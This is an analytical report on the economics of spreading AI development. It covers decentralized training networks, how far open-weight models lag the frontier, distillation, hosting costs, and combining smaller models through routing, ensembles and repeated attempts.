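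The second comparison is with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Only about 6,000 H100s running at a realistic speed would match that peak. In 100 days it would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's but only a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. Home graphics chips have become much faster since 2020, so the same number of volunteers could now supply more. But those volunteers joined during a pandemic to help study the virus, and a language model may not attract as many people.

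Bitcoin shows that a network can attract large investments from strangers by paying them. Epoch AI values its mining infrastructure at about $30 billion. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train AI models, but the same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or six times Grok 4's training compute. However, Epoch AI bases its valuation on the costs of IREN, a publicly traded mining company, and even a network that anyone can join may get most of its hardware from industrial firms.

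From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, leaving room for three to six more years of rapid growth. Those durations fit growth of about fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap between decentralized and frontier runs shrinks. At 20-fold a year, the growth rate of the decentralized runs themselves, they would reach the limits after 1.3 to 2.8 years. After 2.8 years, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would be almost 100 times the size of Grok 4's, and a Bitcoin-sized network could manage a run only about a sixteenth that size.

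Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized training runs to catch up this decade. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund invests in decentralized AI, is more optimistic in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). He cites Epoch AI's finding that decentralized training is growing four times as fast as conventional training and writes that the only question is when the gap will close. He does not mention the supply limits that led Epoch AI to the opposite conclusion.

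### Who took part in 2026

Pluralis's run in May and June 2026 is the best test so far of whether people with small machines will join. Avraham and colleagues required at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200 Mbps download connection. They excluded nearly all data center chips to make the test harder. About 55% of the machines had gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. The rest had professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data center chip that had become the most common model by the end of the run.

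The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer has. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that its runs combine home machines with cloud servers and machines from rental marketplaces. Many contributors therefore probably rented hardware or ran it as a business, rather than lending an idle gaming computer.

More people wanted to join than Pluralis could accommodate. It admitted at most 60 contributors at a time and reached that limit within two days. Over the run, 612 different clients, counted by internet address, asked to join, and 208 got in at least once. Successful applicants typically waited about six hours.

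But the network performed only 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days, about as much as 22 H100s would have done. Completing a training run as large as Grok 4's in the same time would take about 16,000 such networks, or about a million people contributing at once.

Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. After the run opened to the public, the company provided 44 of the training machines and contributors provided about 60. Only the company's machines handled the first and last stages, which contained 12 of the model's 32 layers, and they made up about a quarter of the machines at the other stages. If all the machines were equally fast, contributors did slightly less than half of the work. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the weights, because a contributor who left halfway through could have disrupted the process. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in this respect,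 but hope later runs will be.

Brukhman describes the same run as using thousands of graphics chips, but it had 330 contributing machines in total. He may have been thinking of an earlier run, in which Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. The earlier run used only 36.6 billion tokens, so it took about a twentieth as much compute as the later one.

Covenant-72B used about 15 times as much compute as Pluralis's model, from far fewer participants. Each participant needed a server with eight B200s, which costs several hundred thousand dollars, so few individuals could afford to join. According to Lidin and colleagues, about 24 participants submitted updates in an average round, and the system used updates from about 17 of them, representing the work of roughly 135 chips.

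The run survived a shortage of participants, but the organizers had to notice the problem and change their plan. They had scheduled the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, to decline as training progressed. With fewer participants than planned, each step covered less text, so the rate would have fallen too early. The organizers kept it constant for 13,500 steps, about a week, before letting it decline again.

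Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. Lidin and colleagues report batch sizes and timings that imply a speed of only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the network about 4,000 times slower than the data center.

### What an owner gives up

An owner who contributes a chip to a shared run loses the rent it could have earned. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of a cryptocurrency called Pearl, gives a rental price of $1.50 an hour for an H100 in May 2026. The table estimates the rental value of each amount of compute from that price and a speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

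| Amount of compute | FLOP | H100-hours | Value as rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's 2026 run | 3.1 × 10²² | 21,000 | $32,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 330,000 | $500,000 |
| Folding@home's peak for 100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 million | $22 million |
| A run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $520 million |

Volunteering is plausible in the first row. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) gives a rental price of $0.31 an hour for an RTX 5090, so an owner who lent one for all 40 days of Pluralis's run gave up about $300 in rent, which is as much as some people spend on a hobby. But eight B200s would earn about $23,000 a month at $4 an hour each, and few owners would give that up.

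Small donations of computing power also save a developer little money. Chen trained a model with 2 billion weights on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, using RTX 5090s, for less than $6,900. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the training would have used more than half as much compute as Pluralis's network supplied.

Payment in cryptocurrency can attract professional owners, as it did for Covenant-72B, but their income then depends on the coin's price as well as their work. Pearl illustrates this risk, although its miners don't train a shared model. They perform calculations that are supposed to be useful for AI. The study estimated that mining with a rented H100 earned 9% more than the rent when the coin's price was $0.76. The profit would disappear if the price fell to $0.70.

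The researchers also tried mining on rented RTX 3090s, which should have roughly broken even. In about eight hours they spent $5.70 on rent and received coins worth about $0.95. The standard mining software appeared to contain no code for running AI models, so the network was probably paying for calculations that nobody needed. Covenant-72B's validator protected it better against this.

A share in the finished model would tie contributors' pay to something that customers want. Brukhman argues that this would solve a basic problem of open-weight models, which is that developers bear the high cost of building them while others can copy and benefit from them almost for free. If contributors earned a return, open-weight development would no longer depend on a rich company willing to lose money.

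But a model that anyone can download is hard to charge for. Pluralis's system never gives any contributor all the weights, so customers would have to pay the network. Contributors might then be paid, but the public doesn't get open weights. A contributor's share is also a risky investment. To match the rent in the last row, the model would have to earn $520 million above its running costs, probably within a year or two, before better models replaced it.

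Owners of large modern clusters can lease them to a frontier developer under a guaranteed contract, like those Anthropic's cloud suppliers have, which is much safer than supplying a decentralized network. Someone with one gaming card doesn't have that option. Decentralized networks therefore compete best for small, scattered chips and worst for the large clusters that could close the gap in computing power with frontier developers.

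### Institutions with other motives

Universities, foundations and governments may accept a lower return because they want a model they can study or one that serves their own languages. They can also put the chips in one place to avoid slow connections.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University in 2024, shows how much computing power an independent project can gather. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of which are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the run in September and forecast that pre-training would end on December 1. Pre-training ended on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026).

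By the usual rule, the run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B but 1/200 as much as Grok 4. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reported a plan to use 2.7 × 10²⁴. The run used only 768 chips, in a data center belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, paid for the chips.

Marin wanted dedicated hardware because of trouble training an earlier model. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the team started a 32-billion-weight model on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. Marin's only full-time employee could not keep up with the unstable training and makeshift infrastructure, and the team later moved the run to a stable cluster. Marin now has ten full-time staff at Open Athena, a non-profit. They choose the architecture and data, and publish their plans,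 experiments and mistakes as they go. Outsiders can learn from the project and join the discussion, but they don't control the chips. Marin's next large run will depend on keeping its current donor or finding another.

The 535-billion-weight model still needed fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when pre-training ended. The best indication of how far Marin lags in capability is Snowball, a smaller model that the team has already taken through those stages. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Dial writes that Marin aims to come close to the frontier, where a slightly weaker model is still useful, rather than to become users' first choice.

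Public supercomputers have supplied more compute than either Marin or the internet networks. The Swiss model described in *Apertus* (2025) has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens at CSCS, the national supercomputing center. Its training used 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 14 times as much as Covenant-72B and about 1/75 as much as Grok 4.

A European group is trying to train a larger model on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports experiments by the company Domyn and two institutes of the German research organization Fraunhofer. Their test model has 952 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active for each token. A European Union program selected the group and set the main requirements, including at least 400 billion weights and support for all 24 official EU languages,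 and the group designs the model within those limits.

One copy of the test model runs on 384 chips. The engineers raised the speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per chip, which makes training practical, but they have not yet reported a finished model. At the higher speed, one copy would perform about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, 600 times less than Grok 4's training used. If all of JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips worked equally well on this model, they could do about a tenth of Grok 4's training in that time. Hundreds of other research projects share the machine, so the group is unlikely to get close to that much computing power.

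Project Tapestry would combine the resources of several countries. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, launched it in April to build a platform for training open models across institutions. Participants would contribute to a shared base model, keep their data at home and adapt the model to their needs. India's government-backed BharatGen joined in June, when the AI Alliance described plans to pool data, compute, staff and money.

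By October, two trials had coordinated training across four sites, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026). In one, BharatGen and Monash University in Australia jointly trained a model while each kept its data in its own country. These trials tested the method of cooperation, and Tapestry has not yet produced a large shared model comparable to frontier models.

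The AI Alliance says it plans for a board representing the major contributors to govern the project. That gives members more say than Marin's followers have, though those that can contribute little may not have much. Members have to agree on the base model's data and design and on who pays for it, but each can adapt the model to its own language and laws.

At the rental price above, twenty members could fund a training run the size of Grok 4's for $26 million each, or one at the likely frontier of mid-2026 for perhaps $130 million each. Research, staff and the inefficiency of training across distant sites would raise the cost, but governments routinely spend such sums on shared scientific facilities.

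## Do openly released models spread the capability?

An organization that lacks the chips to train a large model can still use one that somebody else has published. By most estimates, the best open-weight models in 2026 were three to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Open release therefore spreads the use of advanced AI quickly. It does much less to spread development, because the strongest open models come from a few well-funded companies that can stop publishing at any time.

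### How to measure the lag

The basic method is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a general score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

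Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The lag on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag users face. If a new open leader came out every 100 days, always 64 days behind, the average lag would be 64 + 50 = 114 days.

Epoch AI averages over time instead. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in its earlier study of 2023–2025. Because the scores have a margin of error, an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model's central estimate must be higher, the average lag is six months.

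Suppose a closed model scores 100 on January 1, a better one scores 110 on April 1, and an open model scores 99 on June 1. By Raschka's method the lag is five months, because a closed model had reached that level by January 1. Epoch AI's main rule would treat 99 and 100 as a possible tie and count from March 31, the day before the better closed model came out, which gives two months. Because the frontier rises in steps, treating a one-point difference as a tie can change the lag by months.

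A third method compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The research non-profit METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits separate trends to METR's results for open and closed models and finds that open models lag by about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. METR's data are rough. According to METR (2026), the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate, and it has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

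The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the lag on short tasks was below that range and the lag in the simulation was near its low end.

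A model can be further behind on difficult tasks than a general index suggests. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. But in the joint British and American assessment, it completed an average of 17 steps of the same network attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a separate test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

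Public tests probably understate how far open models lag. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI also says open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

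These differences make it hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. On one index, it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. But on Mozilla's average across several benchmarks, the closed models' lead fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened again to 3.3 points, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

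Doubleword's *Prediction*, a post on an AI company's blog, extended the trend of a single index and predicted that open models would catch up on December 3, 2026. It also averaged the lag over 18 tests and found that it had barely changed, at just under five months. The second calculation was the better guide, since Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

These comparisons use models that the public, or at least the testers, can try. Leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. If a company keeps a model to itself for two months, the lag behind the best model in existence is two months longer than the measured lag.

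Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. Open developers may also hold back stronger models, but nobody outside those developers can use them.

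### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that the frontier is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long as the best open model can. When the closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the open model can do the same with tasks of about seven hours. If task length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean a factor of about 4.6, and the open model would manage tasks of about two and a half hours.

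An open model's lag behind the frontier can get shorter in time while the gap in capability grows. In July 2026, Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the frontier, and more likely six. Earlier Chinese models had lagged by longer, but he added that each month now brought more progress.

Estimates of the doubling time vary too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports METR's estimate of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024 and AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The newest models had already exceeded AISI's trend. The table converts several of the measured lags.

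| Open-weight models | Lag in months | Frontier's lead if capability doubles every 5.5 months | Every 4.2 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index (Raschka) | 3.1 | 1.5× | 1.7× | 2.9× |
| Open models, task length (Mozilla) | 4.4 | 1.7× | 2.1× | 4.6× |
| Amazon Ergo, general index (Raschka) | 5.8 | 2.1× | 2.6× | 7.5× |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity (Barry) | 6.5 | 2.3× | 2.9× | 9.5× |

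Only Mozilla's lag comes from task lengths, so the other rows are illustrations. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured both the doubling time and the lag for cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 5.7 months for each, which makes the frontier's lead a factor of two.

Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would draw level after

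log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

With METR's 4.2 months for the frontier instead of 5.5, it would take about three and a half years. The whole gap of 1.74 is also smaller than METR's margin of error for a single model, so this isn't a reliable forecast.

### Why followers stay close

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year as chips and algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write performance p as

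p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ.

Such improvements have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the leaders. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion and a follower $100 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. The follower can now train a model that used to cost $1 billion, but the leader can train one that would have cost $10 billion, so it still has ten times the follower's effective compute.

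Leaders can also widen the gap. If the leader triples its budget while the follower's stays the same, its advantage grows to a factor of thirty. Unpublished improvements in algorithms increase it further. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing similar about GPT-4 in 2023. When developers don't publish their methods, ideas spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

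The performance effect stops mattering when a task has little room for improvement. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Followers catch up completely on such tasks, although a leader may keep its customers because they already use its other products.

General gains in efficiency are too slow to explain a lag of a few months. If efficiency tripled every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years, to match the leader's current model. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, slightly above the 147.4 of Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 86 times less than Grok 4. At a threefold yearly gain, a reduction that large would take about four years.

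The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Still, followers evidently have other ways to save. They know from the leaders' results which goals are achievable, and they can read the research that other open developers publish. American export controls also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to economize. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions that these developers make extensive use of "mixture of experts" designs, which activate only the parts of a model relevant to a query.

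Experience also helps. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's results mainly to skill, since its team published the first model in the series in 2021. Z.ai also doesn't have to repeat pre-training for each release. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training.

### Could followers keep pace by distillation alone?

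Distillation is the most disputed of these savings. The follower sends many prompts to a stronger model, records the answers, throws out those that fail a check, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. This can be much cheaper than reinforcement learning because the recorded solutions already contain every step. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a difficult task hundreds of times before it finds a solution.

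American developers complain that Chinese companies distill their models. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably mostly Fable, to train Kimi K3, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation for the model's performance. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

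Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has reached a similar conclusion. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* cites his view that distillation isn't enough to explain the model's performance, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that he considers the model genuinely capable. His opinion is more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people believed that its Chinese competitors were merely copying.

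The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building exploits. This could be because closed models refuse most such requests, which leaves few answers to copy. But only a month after Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is much better at this. Either Z.ai found a way around the refusals or it developed the skill through its own training. Z.ai says all the gains came from later training, but that doesn't show which happened, since developers usually add distilled answers at that stage.

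Even perfect distillation would leave a lag. A follower can't copy a model until it has access to it, and then it has to collect answers, train and publish. If that takes d months, a developer that relies on distillation alone can at best reach

A(t) = F(t − d),

where A is its capability and F that of the best model it can query. It would also stop improving if the leaders stopped, or if they used their best models only internally. A follower that adds reinforcement learning of its own can surpass the model it copied, but it then has to pay for more of the research itself.

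Leaders can lengthen d by hiding a model's reasoning, closing suspicious accounts or delaying releases. Anthropic's short-lived policy of degrading answers for suspected competitors would have had the same effect. Closed developers could also gain an advantage that followers can't copy from outputs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will start training models directly on user feedback, which followers with few users can't do.

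Distillation can't replace the leading developers, because someone has to pay to find out what works. If the leaders didn't, today's followers would have to fund that research themselves, and their models would cost far more to develop.

### Who can run the models

Weights are free to copy, but the largest models need a lot of hardware to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts Kimi K3's weights at about 1.56 terabytes, even in a compressed format that stores most of them in roughly 4 bits each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the model. Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 chips. vLLM, a common program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300s, and a busy service needs several such groups.

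At the rental price in the previous section, 64 H100s would cost about $70,000 a month. A university or a medium-sized company could pay that, but a household couldn't. People with less hardware have to run weaker models. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the leading model scored about 63, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 40.

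The lag for someone with a gaming computer is therefore longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year. If that still holds, frontier capability does reach homes, but only after the frontier has doubled several times.

Most users don't need to own hardware, because almost any cloud company can host an open model. This weakens the developer's control over price. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. Customers can also switch hosts and keep the same model, which isn't possible with a closed model that only its developer and a few partners sell. But they still depend on another company's data center, often a hyperscaler's.

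Running a model reliably also takes skill. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% of those users had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models (Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure*, 2026). Mozilla blames poor tools and lack of trust more than the models' quality.

### Who makes them, and who earns the money

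The strongest open models come from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Amazon. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, Alibaba is one of China's largest, and Moonshot was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese companies built seven of the eight. Open release has thus added a second group of central developers, mostly in China, which reduces the American companies' dominance but does not make development widely accessible.

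Outsiders can modify these models but can't rebuild them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with everything needed to reconstruct its training data. The Swiss model Apertus is an exception because its makers published its data and code, but it is much weaker than the leading models.

Closed providers still collect most of the money. On OpenRouter they took 96% of the revenue from May to September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Mozilla puts open models' share of use at about a third. If a third of the tokens brought in 4% of the revenue, a token from a closed model cost on average about

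(96 / 4) × (1/3) / (2/3) = 12

times as much as one from an open model. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and it doesn't see what people run on their own machines.

Low revenue is good for users, who get much the same work for less money. In the AISI tests, for example, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. But low revenue also makes it harder for developers to pay for the next model. Interconnects argues that the long-term position of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts further investment.

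### When developers stop publishing

A company that gives its weights away has to earn money elsewhere, and several have become less open. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when the model was only 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. But in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but withheld those of others, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The French company Mistral released its first model without restrictions, but it published Mistral Medium 3.5 under a license with terms that depend on a company's revenue.

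Others have moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon released Ergo in December 2026. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a Meta researcher quoted by Big Technology, says that at large companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, a few researchers usually decide whether to release a model openly, and that the decision can change within a week. Anyone who builds on the next open model depends on such decisions.

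Nobody can take back weights that are already public, but the models do fall behind. If every open developer stopped publishing weights and the length of tasks that frontier models can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, the frontier's lead over the last open models would grow from a factor of 1.7 to almost 8 within a year. The old models would still do everything they could before, and people could continue to train them for particular uses.

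Non-profit and public projects would then be the main source of new open models. Marin's Snowball was already about a year behind comparable open-weight models, which were behind the frontier. Without the companies' releases, new open models would probably be more than a year behind the frontier, at least until such projects had much more money.

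## Can many smaller models together match one large model?

Developers whose models are weaker than frontier models could try combining them. One developer's model might be good at chemistry, another's at contracts and a third's at programming, and a coordinating program would send each job to the right model. The developers could train their models separately, which avoids the heavy data traffic of training one model together. If the combined system matched a frontier model, they could together offer frontier capability even though none of them could build it alone.

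### General ability from specialized parts

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave an influential version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services" rather than a single agent. These services would be a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating text or designing aircraft. One of the tasks would be to develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

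Drexler suggested matching tasks with services by describing each as a long list of numbers, with a task's numbers close to those of the services that can do it. A program would look up the nearest service or, if none was close enough, have a development service build one. The lookup is the easy part, since by 2017 an algorithm could find the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds.

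Drexler expected AI systems to specialize for the same reason people do. Engineering and finance overlap so little that different people can learn them in parallel, and a company can employ both kinds of expert. He wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default". Large language models have since weakened that argument, because a single model can write code, translate and answer questions about chemistry. Drexler thought AI services were compatible with many independent developers or with one dominant leader, so he didn't predict that ownership would spread. He thought a leader could pull ahead if its private tools sped up its research.

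Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, want to spread ownership of AI. They propose "expert orchestration", in which programs called judges measure what each of thousands of existing models does well, and a router sends each question to the most suitable one. Today the developer of an excellent legal model has to persuade people to leave their usual assistant, learn another interface and pay for another subscription. With a router, the developer would only need the best model for legal questions. Several members of the team work for Martian, a company that develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

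They acknowledge that many specialized models would be adapted from large general ones. In that case, orchestration would let more companies sell AI, but those companies would still depend on whoever trained the general models.

Researchers at Google DeepMind think a network of agents might achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it could do any task people routinely do, before any single system does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report by having one agent find company filings, another extract the revenue figures and a third run code to analyze the trends. None of the agents could write the report alone, but they differ mainly in their tools, so a single model with all of those tools might do the whole job.

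Their economic argument is stronger. Businesses that don't need the best model create demand for many cheaper, specialized agents. Tomašev and colleagues present this as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for, not as a finding. They also note that the agents could be copies of one model. Such a network would still depend on a single developer.

### Ways to combine models

In *routing*, a program chooses a model before any model has answered. It learns from past results to predict how well each model will answer a question and how much that will cost. A *cascade* starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one if a judge scores the answer low.

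An *ensemble* combines several answers to the same question, for example by a vote. The answers can come from one model or from several. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) points out that repeated answers from one model can make it more reliable but can't add another model's strengths.

Another kind of ensemble averages the models' probabilities for the next token. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 0.4. Tossing a coin to decide which model picks the token gives it the same probability, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and only one model has to run. Averaging therefore does no better than switching between the models at random. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) uses this equivalence to reduce the computation that ensembles need.

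In a *debate*, models read one another's answers, criticize them and revise their own. This takes many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that a debate among K models over T rounds costs as much as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the answer takes up. With five models, three rounds and r = 0.5, that is 35 attempts.

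*Division of labor* means splitting a job into parts and giving them to different agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between systems where a coordinator directs all the agents, systems where the agents exchange messages directly, and mixtures of the two.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

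1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one of n = 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With different models, each attempt has its own p, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), again assuming independence.

Repeated attempts make small models look very competitive. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a model with a twentieth of the weights can make 20 attempts with the compute the large model uses for one. If the large model succeeds 60% of the time, the small one needs a success rate of only 4.5% per attempt to have the same chance of succeeding at least once.

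| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds | Attempts needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 88% | 16 |
| 1% | 18% | 161 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1,609 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

In the lower rows, p is near zero and the chance of success is roughly n × p, so a model that is ten times less likely to succeed needs about ten times as many attempts. If a model lacks an essential piece of knowledge, p may be exactly zero.

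The formula also counts a task as solved if any of the 20 answers is correct, but a user needs to know which one. For computer programs, a good set of tests can identify a correct one. Other tasks need a judge, which will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose p is 0.1 and the judge accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%, of the answers it accepts are correct. If p is 0.01, only 17% are, so a weaker model needs a more accurate judge for its accepted answers to be as reliable.

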